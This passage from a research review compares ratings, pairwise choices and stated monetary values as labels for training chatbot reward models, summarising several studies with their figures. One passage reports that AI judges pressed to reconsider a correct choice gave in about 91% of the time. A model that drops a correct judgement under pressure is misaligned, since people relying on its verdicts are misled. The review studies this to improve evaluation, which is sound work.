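|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Small | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The effect declined and became negative when differences were random, but stayed positive when they were small. This fits the idea that large differences in other attributes can reverse an effect. But with small differences, the effect did not decline steadily as the list grew, which does not fit the amplification result well.

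They also reanalysed an experiment by Bansak and colleagues on hotel rooms with 4 to 22 attributes. The effects of minor features such as pillows changed sign between versions, and most attributes changed rank in importance, though the view and the internet connection had stable effects. But few of the estimates were statistically significant, and an effect close to zero can easily change sign by chance. The theory shows how salience could distort comparisons, but these tests don't establish how often it does.

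In *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) had 65 people choose between newspaper pages with different infographics. Adding a scale or a national average had by far the largest effect on their choices. The researchers warn that this was also the most visible difference, and that ratings of single pages, which they did not collect, might give a different order.

### Asking for a choice and then a decision to buy

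A shopper can prefer one product to another without wanting either. Conjoint surveys often allow for this with a "none of these" option. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a two-question alternative, in which people first choose the best available product and then say whether they would buy it.

People took their budget into account when asked whether they would buy, but not when asked to choose a favourite. A model that allowed for this difference extracted 30% more information from the survey than a standard model with a single question, roughly the gain from asking 30% more people. The standard model also overestimated the prices that companies would charge in a competitive market.

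A labelling screen could ask which answer is better and then whether the winner is fit to send. If t is the lowest score that a labeller finds acceptable, a simple model of the answers is

P(B preferred to A) = σ( r(B) − r(A) ) and P(B fit to send) = σ( r(B) − t ).

In the mould example, the rubric totals were 1 for A, 3 for B and 6 for the safe answer C. With a threshold of 5, an ideal labeller would prefer B to A 88% of the time, but would call B fit to send only 12% of the time and C 73% of the time.

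Like ratings, the extra question can teach a reward model about a quality that never differs within a pair. This requires data that include both safe and dangerous answers, and labellers who apply a similar threshold to different prompts. Training raises the weight on avoiding dangerous mixtures each time a labeller accepts C, even if C appears only beside other safe answers. When a labeller rejects B, training lowers the weights on B's merits. Safe-or-unsafe labels attached to comparisons work the same way.

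Hung and colleagues' finding about budgets also suggests that a second question can make people consider something they set aside while choosing. Whether it would do so for safety is unknown. A labeller who has just picked B over a worse answer may be inclined to accept B, since poor products can look better beside each other than alone. Asking about acceptability before showing the second answer would avoid this, but the labeller would then have nothing to compare the first answer with. When the winner is acceptable, the format also doesn't record whether the losing answer was acceptable too.

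## The same chatbot answers rated singly and compared in pairs

Shoppers' preferences can reverse when they rate products instead of choosing between them, but products like microwaves are easier to judge than chatbot answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the first systematic test of the two formats on chatbot answers. Ratings and choices gave different results for almost 60% of pairs, mostly because one format recorded a tie and the other a winner.

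### Two groups judge the same answers

Bansal and colleagues gathered 5,200 instructions, mostly from a public set of human-written prompts, and sampled five answers to each from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. GPT-3.5 gave about 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7 and made about 46,500 pairwise comparisons. For a random sample of 500 of these pairs, four people compared each pair, and four rated each of the 1,000 answers on its own. In both formats, the annotators were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own judgement.

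The researchers then converted the ratings into choices. A 5 for one answer and a 4 for the other counted as a preference for the first, and two 5s counted as a tie. For human judgments, they used the rounded average of three ratings and the majority of three choices.

Parts of this procedure make disagreement more likely. Thirteen people rated the answers and thirteen others compared them, so any difference between the formats includes ordinary differences between people. Rounding the average ratings creates extra ties, since 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6, while the instructions for comparing answers were to use the "equally good/bad" option sparingly. GPT-3.5 did not have that option. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and recorded a tie if its choice changed, so a tie could mean that the order affected its choice.

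### More ties than reversals

The results for the two kinds of annotator were:

| Ratings and choices for the same pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs when people judged the answers and 58% when GPT-3.5 did. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) The lower-rated answer won the comparison in about a quarter of the disagreements for people and a smaller share for GPT-3.5.

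A rater who ties two answers in one format but not the other may still have weighed them the same way in both. Someone who thinks A is slightly better than B could give both a 6 and still pick A when asked to choose. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two AI judges. On a ten-point scale, the two answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners when comparing the answers directly, though the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question.

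When ratings and pairwise choices both produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% expected by chance. But people also disagree with each other when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the majority of the other three, counting half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, agreement between people's ratings and choices was 63.1%, so changing the format seems to have made about as much difference as changing the annotator.

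That comparison makes the two formats look slightly more consistent with each other than they are. Each format's label combines three people's judgements and should be steadier than one person's choice, so agreement between formats should have been higher if format made no difference. The half-point rule also inflates agreement, since random answers in the same proportions would score about 56%. A clean test would have included a second group of raters and a second group of choosers, to measure how much two groups using the same format disagree.

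People often change their preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, too, people's ratings were somewhat closer in pairs where the two formats disagreed on the winner, differing by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 where the formats agreed.

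### What annotators gave as reasons

The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* reports that people favored denser answers when rating them individually but preferred accuracy when comparing them. That would be the opposite of the usual complaint about comparisons. But the paper's discussion of its main example and the annotators' comments both describe the reverse of what the abstract reports.

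These comments come from a smaller exercise with 50 instructions, in which three people explained each rating or choice. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling. Neither answer contained a blank. The first was short. The second told a rambling story about two people and an orange, then answered its own question. Two of the three people who compared them picked the story, and one called the short answer boring. The raters gave the short answer a 4 and the story a 2, mainly because the story broke so many rules.

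Another instruction asked what the video game series Age of Empires was and supplied a passage about it. One answer summarised the passage and the other copied it. All three people who compared them preferred the copy because it had more detail. But when the answers were rated singly, the summary scored 5 and the copy 4, and two raters complained about the copying.

Both of these answers also stopped in mid-sentence. Four of the six raters' comments mentioned this, but none of the three comments on the comparison did. Critics of comparison would expect that, but the people comparing the answers may still have noticed the flaw, since people explaining a choice have little reason to mention a flaw that both answers have. One of the people who compared the peeling answers did point out that neither had a blank, and then chose on other grounds.

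A third example supports the abstract. The task was to write a question about how often something happens without giving away the answer. Two of the three people who compared the responses picked the one they thought followed the rules better. The people who rated each response singly were happy with both and scored the other one slightly higher. Bansal and colleagues published only three examples of disagreement, too few to establish what either format generally rewards.

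Their larger dataset shows no sign that comparisons favoured longer answers. The answers people chose and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length either. But Alpaca's answers were limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for padding.

### Reward models do better under their own format

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings, using a squared-error loss, and another on its pairwise choices, leaving out ties and using the Bradley–Terry loss. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Annotators then compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, counting a tie as half a win.

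When people judged by choosing, an answer picked at random from Alpaca's 64 won 33.9% of the time. Using the reward model trained on ratings to pick the answer raised this to 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and using the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on choices, so training on choices no longer had an advantage. The 0.7-point difference corresponds to about four of the 553 instructions, which is too few to show that training on ratings worked better.

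The pattern was clearer in further tests with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The figures are win rates against DaVinci-003:

| Test | Judged by choices: trained on ratings | Judged by choices: trained on choices | Judged by ratings: trained on ratings | Judged by ratings: trained on choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Smaller reward model, ratings converted to choices | 45% | 47.3% | 46% | 42.0% |
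| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected answers | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% |

The second row matters most because both of its reward models used the Bradley–Terry loss, so the labels must have caused the difference. Random mistakes in the labels are an unlikely explanation, because a reward model made worse by them should do worse than the other under both kinds of evaluation.

This is the study's best evidence that ratings and choices measure partly different things. It doesn't show which is closer to what users need, because the study evaluated answers only by those two methods. GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels, so the results in the table could reflect that model's biases. The human evaluations don't have this problem, but they showed only half of the pattern.

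### Seeing both answers without having to choose

Bansal and colleagues collected a third kind of label to separate the effect of seeing both answers from the effect of having to choose. Annotators saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. When these ratings were converted into choices, they disagreed with the single ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Using the same scale hardly reduced the disagreement, which suggests that seeing the other answer caused it, as in Hsee's experiments with dictionaries and programmers.

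The inference is weak, though, because the researchers didn't report how much of the 58% came from ties, or how often a second set of single ratings would have disagreed with the first.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, ran a better-controlled version with professional translators. The same three people judged each translation in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations shown side by side, or simply said which of the two was better. A formula turned the marked errors into a score. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

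| Measure | Errors marked, one shown | Errors marked, two shown | Better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement was highest when translators saw both versions but still marked errors in each. Choosing a winner improved agreement little over judging one translation at a time. Ties were rarest when translations were judged singly. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite because a scale from 1 to 7 is much coarser than a score built from many marked errors. The number of ties therefore depends more on the scale than on whether people compared.

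Two formats gave the same ranking of a pair of translations 64% of the time when they differed only in whether translators saw the translations singly or side by side, 63% when they differed only in the kind of response translators gave, and 55% when they differed in both. Both differences seem to matter, and by similar amounts. But some of the disagreement must again be ordinary inconsistency, and some may be due to timing, since the translators marked the single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024.

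Song and colleagues also measured how often a translator who marked an error in one version marked it in the other when both versions contained the same wording. For Chinese to English, the share rose from 27% when translators saw one version at a time to 68% when they saw two. For English to German, it rose from 45% to 79%. These translators did not ignore mistakes just because both versions shared them. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, since consistency also rose, by about half as much, between translations that had not appeared together. The measure also leaves out any error that a translator missed in both versions.

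Side-by-side viewing also helped with accuracy. In Chinese to English, translators marked a larger number of serious accuracy errors when they saw two versions, and a check of 50 passages found that they had not marked many of these errors before. Evaluability would predict this for translations that contradict each other.

A translation's score didn't seem to depend much on the translation shown beside it, either. GPT-4's German translations were shown beside those of two other systems and received average scores of −0.29 and −0.31, where lower is better. Both systems were similar in quality to GPT-4, so pairing it with a much worse system might still have improved its scores.

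The results may not apply to ordinary labelling, because marking errors forces a translator to examine each version, while someone who only has to pick a winner can stop at the first obvious difference. AI evaluators didn't benefit in the same way. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) had three language models report the errors in translations, seeing either one or two at a time. When they saw two, they were better at ranking translations by accuracy and fluency and raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, found 38.9% of the errors when it saw one translation and 32.5% when it saw two.

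### Whether people agree more when they compare

An early argument for comparisons was that annotators agree more when they compare than when they rate, and recent evidence partly supports this. For the painting experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, agreement was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Each expert made many comparisons per painting but gave only one rating on each dimension, which alone would make the comparisons steadier, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

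The advantage of comparison may be much smaller for chatbot answers. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people rate two answers to a prompt from 1 to 100 and then say which they preferred. In the written part of the study, about nine people judged the answers to each of 100 prompts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.22 for the choices. The answers appeared one after the other, and people had already rated both when they chose, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have agreed if they had only compared the answers.

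The same people gave both judgements, so their ties can be compared with their ratings. The two answers' ratings differed by 42 points on average when people named a winner, but by only 3 when they called a tie. Bansal and colleagues found a much weaker link, probably in part because different people rated and compared the answers. Longer answers received higher ratings, so a preference for length can affect ratings as well as choices.

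Single ratings are also unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from existing data. This changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that some annotators have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it.

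Averaging ratings from more people makes them more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Broukhim and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.24 for one person's rating of a written answer and 0.74 for the average of about nine people's ratings. Most training data have far fewer than nine judgements per answer.

### Choices that people fail to recognise as not their own

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the person had selected it. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 reported none of the four swaps. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

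One participant picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by describing the link with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer instead, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the substituted answer in this way, while 34.5% still matched the answer the person had really chosen and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Many people may therefore have remembered what they liked about their choice without noticing that the answer on the screen was different.

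The experiment suggests that many choices are weakly held, but it can't show that comparison is the cause, because Wu didn't include a group who gave single ratings and then saw altered scores. People also saw only one answer when they missed the swap, whereas many labelling screens keep both visible. People miss similar changes in surveys without pairs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed people's stated opinions on moral questions, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals. Many then defended the opposite of what they had first said.

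AI judges had a different weakness. Wu falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the other answer, and nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu described the choice correctly and pressed them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

To test how unreliable choices affect reward models, Wu then trained two models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some of the pairs. In the smaller model, swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on new pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5. The average score gap between winners and losers shrank much faster, so developers who check only accuracy could easily miss the damage. The smaller model's gap fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 33% were.

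In Wu's test, wrong labels on close pairs did more harm than wrong labels on clear ones. Annotators are least reliable on close pairs, but the test exaggerates the problem. It reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, which teaches the model the opposite preference, while annotators who can't decide would get about half of those labels right.

The reward model also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Swapping half of the labels left no information about which answer was better, and the scores were nearly all the same. The ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15, but the order of the scores still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. So a reward model can come to favour long answers partly because its labels are unreliable,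 even if the annotators don't care about length. Noisy ratings might have the same effect, but Wu trained only on choices.

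## Reward models trained on ratings, choices and prices

Ratings and choices can disagree about many pairs and still produce equally good reward models. Testing this requires carefully collected ratings and choices of the same responses, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released. It found that the format mattered little, provided that training used how much better the preferred response was. Ordinary choices don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another, so other researchers have asked labellers what a better answer is worth in money, or had them compare answers to different prompts.

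### Ratings and choices from the same screen

The annotators read a prompt and two responses. They first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote down their reasons. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid.

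Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three closest judgements, then dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely (10%) and pairs whose average rounded to zero (22%). This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, largely because they had removed the hard cases.

The ratings and choices matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. When two responses had the same rating on the five-point helpfulness scale, annotators still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

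In *Peering Through Preferences*, by contrast, ratings and choices disagreed on most pairs. One likely reason is that its raters saw one response at a time and other people made the choices, whereas the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* saw both responses while rating each one and then chose between them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore compares response scales and training losses, but it can't show what happens when labellers see only one response, where evaluability predicts the largest changes.

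### Using the strength of a preference

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from the same Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Some learned the ratings with a squared-error loss, which is called regression. Others learned the choices with one of three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. If g is the winner's score minus the loser's, and m is 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, ordinary or strong preference, the versions are

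regular: −log σ(g)

margin: −log σ(g − m)

scaled: −m log σ(g).

Suppose the annotators rated one response much better than the other (m = 3), but the reward model scores it only 1 point higher. The regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss pushes the model toward a wider gap when the preference is stronger, while the scaled loss counts a strong preference as three copies of a slight one.

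The team also trained a combined model, which learned the helpfulness ratings first and then the choices. To improve it further, they extrapolated, moving its parameters further in the direction in which the second stage had already changed them. They tested every model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories, two of which appear here beside the overall score:

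| Training data and loss | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 |
| Choices, regular | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Choices, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 |
| Choices, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 |
| Ratings, then choices (scaled) | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 |

The best model trained on choices alone scored within 0.3 points of the best one trained on ratings alone, which is too close to favour either format. Combining the two gave the top score, but it beat ratings alone with only one of the three losses. Training the ratings model further on choices with the regular or margin loss gave 92.7 and 93.0, no better than ratings alone.

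The written reasons did not help. A model that read both responses and wrote a comparison before naming the winner scored 88.1, while one that only named the winner scored 90.0. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, had more success with a reward model that reads both responses. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly on data like its training data and 74.4% on less familiar prompts, compared with 65.8% and 70.9% for a model that scored responses separately. The two models were about equal on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues trained on about 260,000 human comparisons, far more than Wang and colleagues, which may explain the different results. Both studies changed only the reward model's input, so neither shows what labellers should see.

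### Trade-offs between prompts

The strength of a preference also matters because training can improve some answers at the expense of others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) distinguish ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better, from cardinal feedback, which records how much better it is. They prove that no algorithm that learns only from ordinal feedback can always find the policy a developer would most prefer.

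The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one policy corrects a wrong dose in a medical answer, another improves the style of a birthday poem, and the two are otherwise identical. The developer can have only one of them. Here is how much two companies might value each improvement:

| Company | Correct dose | Better style | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a health service | 10 | 1 | The one that corrects the dose |
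| Sells greeting cards | 1 | 10 | The one that improves the poem |

Both companies would choose the correct dose over the wrong one and the better poem over the worse one, so they would produce identical comparison data however many choices of this kind they made. An algorithm given identical data has to return the same policy to both, and that policy is wrong for one of them.

The problem persists because training usually can't improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

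Bradley–Terry could be defended on the grounds that it estimates strength of preference from how consistently people choose, which the proof leaves out by assuming that choices never vary. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people would almost always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and would be just as consistent in rejecting dangerous medical advice, so the two improvements would look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so consistency on that pair can't be measured.

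### Asking what a better answer is worth

Their alternative comes from economics, where researchers often ask people how much they would pay for something. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses, taken from Anthropic's public data and Chatbot Arena. For each pair, they picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Instead of using money, some labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

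The stated values look sensible in the two examples in the paper. The value was 6.34 when the better response explained common data structures and the other consisted of a spreadsheet error code. It was 0.13 for two responses that both explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably.

These values replace the choices in training. If v is the value given for the better response, the loss is

loss = ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − v )².

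If a labeller would pay 5 and the reward model scores the better response 2 points higher, the loss is 9. The researchers first divide each labeller's values by their standard deviation, so that labellers who name large sums don't dominate. In their experiments, they use a version of DPO with this loss.

The best evidence from people comes from 401 small trials. Labellers compared the responses of two models that differed on only three prompts, put a value on each difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the values favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. Because the same labeller supplied both the values and the overall preference, the trials partly test whether people are consistent with themselves. In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact values, training on them raised the average reward 50%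 more than training on choices did, but real labellers are never that precise.

A third experiment trained a full chatbot on the labellers' data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the test pairs by whether the better response was better in substance or in style:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on values |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
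| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that training on choices directs effort to style that should go to substance. The differences are consistent with this, but both policies ranked the more substantive response first less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The results also depended heavily on β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a tenth of the penalty, the first row became 50.0% against 65.0%, and with two and a half times the penalty it was 34.0% for both. The idea is promising, but this experiment doesn't establish how large the gain is.

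### How noisy the stated values are

Labellers in this study did not actually pay the amounts they stated, so they lost no money by answering carelessly. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly. But people rarely buy a single improved chatbot answer, and may have little idea what one is worth. Ghafouri and colleagues' concern that some annotators have no real opinion also applies here, because a labeller without one can still type a number.

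Disagreement between labellers also adds noise. In a small check, their judgements matched only about 67% of the time, and each training pair had a single labeller. Dividing by each labeller's standard deviation corrects for those who name large sums, but it also shrinks the values of someone who happened to see more serious errors. The squared loss makes extreme answers influential, since missing a value by 10 adds a hundred times as much loss as missing it by 1.

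Still, the values can't be pure noise, because a model trained on them predicted new values with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The labellers reported that naming a value took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. If the scale is the main worry, a developer could use the order of the values and ignore their size. Kaufmann and colleagues do this with other signals of preference strength, such as response times, by ranking preferences only against others from the same annotator or a similar group.

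Even perfectly accurate values would not reveal the weight of a quality that both responses share, because the responses do not differ in it. A labeller might pay a little more for mould answer B than for answer A because B explains how long to leave the mixture on. That amount would not reflect the chlorine, since following either answer produces it. The extra amount the labeller would pay for the safe answer C over B would reflect it.

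### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparing answers to different prompts is another way to capture qualities missing from same-prompt comparisons. In the earlier example, both answers to one prompt were honest and both answers to another were false. Suppose a judge chooses between an honest answer to the first prompt, with a polish of 1, and a false answer to the second, with a polish of 2. Their true scores are 5 and 2, so the judge prefers the honest answer about 95% of the time, and training raises the weight on honesty. Such comparisons also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale.

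People can often compare responses to different prompts by judging which better answers its own prompt. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-3.5 to do this. When both responses had won their original comparisons against other responses to the same prompts, or both had lost, the judges still preferred one 71% of the time. For example, a suggestion to bathe an itchy dog and a confused refusal to share a chilli recipe had both lost, but the dog advice won when the two were compared.

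When the judges compared a response that had won its original comparison with one that had lost, they preferred the losing response 19% of the time and called a tie 28% of the time, so a response can evidently win a comparison without being good. People agreed somewhat less across prompts than within them, at 62% versus 69% for summaries and 68.8% versus 70.1% for conversations.

The team then trained policies on both kinds of comparison. These policies beat the reference answers more often than policies trained only on ordinary comparisons, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 points on conversations. Some of that gain could have come from having twice as many comparisons, but an even mix of the two kinds, with the total held constant, still gave a gain of 4.2 points on summaries. GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so part of the improvement may reflect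 its preferences.

Some comparisons between answers to different prompts make little sense. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. A labeller could prefer the recipe because it is useful or a refusal to help with the theft because it is responsible, so the instructions would have to specify which quality matters more. Such comparisons are hardest to make for safety, where developers would need them most.

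*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) tested the idea on a larger scale with simulated annotators. They chose between responses using an existing reward model's scores, and made more mistakes when the scores were close. Across six language models and two datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, new reward models were better at picking the best of 500 responses when they were trained on comparisons between responses to random prompts rather than responses to the same prompt.

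The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses to the same prompt. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from larger differences in score, which led to fewer labelling mistakes. Real labellers would probably gain less, because the simulated judge could compare a recipe with a refusal without difficulty.

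Sun and colleagues also replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a simple classifier that learns to label each response separately as a winner or a loser. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not predict the probability of each choice. The classifier did better than Bradley–Terry when more than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but worse when the labels were cleaner. Changing the loss still doesn't teach the model to value a quality that both responses in each pair share. If both answers in every pair are equally honest, half of the honest answers win and half lose, as with the false ones, so nothing in the labels trains the classifier to reward honesty.

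### Learning from ratings and comparisons together

Developers can fit a single set of scores to both ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. The imaginary item's score, θ₀, is a threshold that the model learns from the data. A comparison of a and b depends on θ_a − θ_b, and a rating of a depends on θ_a − θ₀. With yes-or-no ratings, this is essentially the two-question format in which labellers choose the better answer and then say whether it is fit to send.

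In simulations with 100 items, comparisons, ratings and an even mix recovered the true scores about equally well. Mixing helped when getting the best items right mattered most, a comparison cost several times as much as a rating, and the ratings came first and determined which items to compare. The cheaper ratings identified the promising items, and the comparisons then distinguished between them. In the best case, accuracy, measured as a correlation, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both.

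That result came from a simulation with a budget equal to 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, while most chatbot responses receive only a few judgements. The simulated judges also gave each quality the same weight in both formats, so the study leaves out the preference reversals found in people. Fageot and colleagues show that mixing the formats can make better use of a budget, but they don't show that it corrects biased judgements.

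*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that gives two responses separate helpfulness scores and also ranks them. During training, the judge gets 4 points for the right ranking and loses half a point if its scores and ranking disagree. The penalty makes the scores and ranking consistent, but it wouldn't correct a judge that undervalues the same quality in both.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) isolate what ratings add. When one prompt has several responses, the squared error splits into the error in the differences between responses and the error in their average. For example, if the ratings are 4 and 2 and the reward model predicts 3 and 1, the difference is right but the average is one point too low. They trained one set of reward models on both parts, a second set with the averages shuffled between prompts, and a third on the differences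 alone. With two responses, training on the differences alone fits the same information as training on stated values.

Each reward model then scored responses to 1,123 new prompts, and the researchers kept the top 30%. With the larger of two model sizes, the responses selected by the model trained on both parts were rated 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by the model trained on differences alone. Yet the model trained on differences alone was slightly more accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%. It would therefore have scored higher on a test like RewardBench, which doesn't compare scores across prompts.

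Reward models trained on choices learn something about the overall quality of answers to a prompt, even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score from three such models' scores, estimating the average from separate responses. The quality of the selected responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so the averages must have contained useful information, presumably because the networks generalise between prompts. Comparison data still has a gap, but it is smaller in practice than the algebra alone would suggest.

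### Whether honesty and safety gained weight

None of these studies measured how much weight a trained reward model gives to honesty or safety. The nearest evidence is RewardBench's safety category, which tests whether a reward model scores refusing an unsafe request above complying with it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the regular choice model scored 90.5 in this category and the ratings model scored 94.6. But the margin model, trained on the same choices, also scored 94.6, so training on choices can't by itself explain the lower score. The training data contained no unsafe content, so the safety scores must depend on what the Llama model had already learned and how much of that was preserved by training on ordinary requests.

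Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much weight a reward model gives to a quality. Suppose two reward models both give polish a weight of 1, but one gives honesty a weight of 0.1 and the other a weight of 4. If the test pairs differ only in honesty, both models get every pair right. But if the false answer has two more points of polish than the honest one, the first model scores the false answer higher and the second scores the honest answer higher. To measure the weight of honesty, researchers would have to compare how far the score moves when only an answer's honesty changes with how far it moves when only its polish changes. They would need to do this for reward models trained on ratings, choices and stated values of the same responses, including responses that labellers had seen alone.

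The policies trained on choices and on stated values differed by 0.4 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This doesn't suggest a large change in honesty. TruthfulQA also tests the policy rather than the reward model, and the policy's answers depend on what it knows as well as on what training rewarded.

Feedback on single responses can also teach a reward model the wrong thing about safety. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on what chatbot users wrote after reading an answer, without using any pairs. Their larger model was correct on 69.7% of the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial style, compared with 42% to 63% for eight established reward models. The training data and starting models also differed, so the lack of pairs may not explain the higher accuracy. Users also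 complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request, and the researchers had to correct the labels on 572 of these refusals among some 186,000 examples. Without those corrections, their smaller model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

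## AI judges and irrelevant changes of style

To test whether comparison exaggerates conspicuous differences, researchers can change only an answer's style and see whether the verdict changes. AI judges suit this test because they can assess thousands of answers, both side by side and one at a time, without remembering earlier ones. They also supply the labels for many reward models, so their faults matter beyond the experiment.

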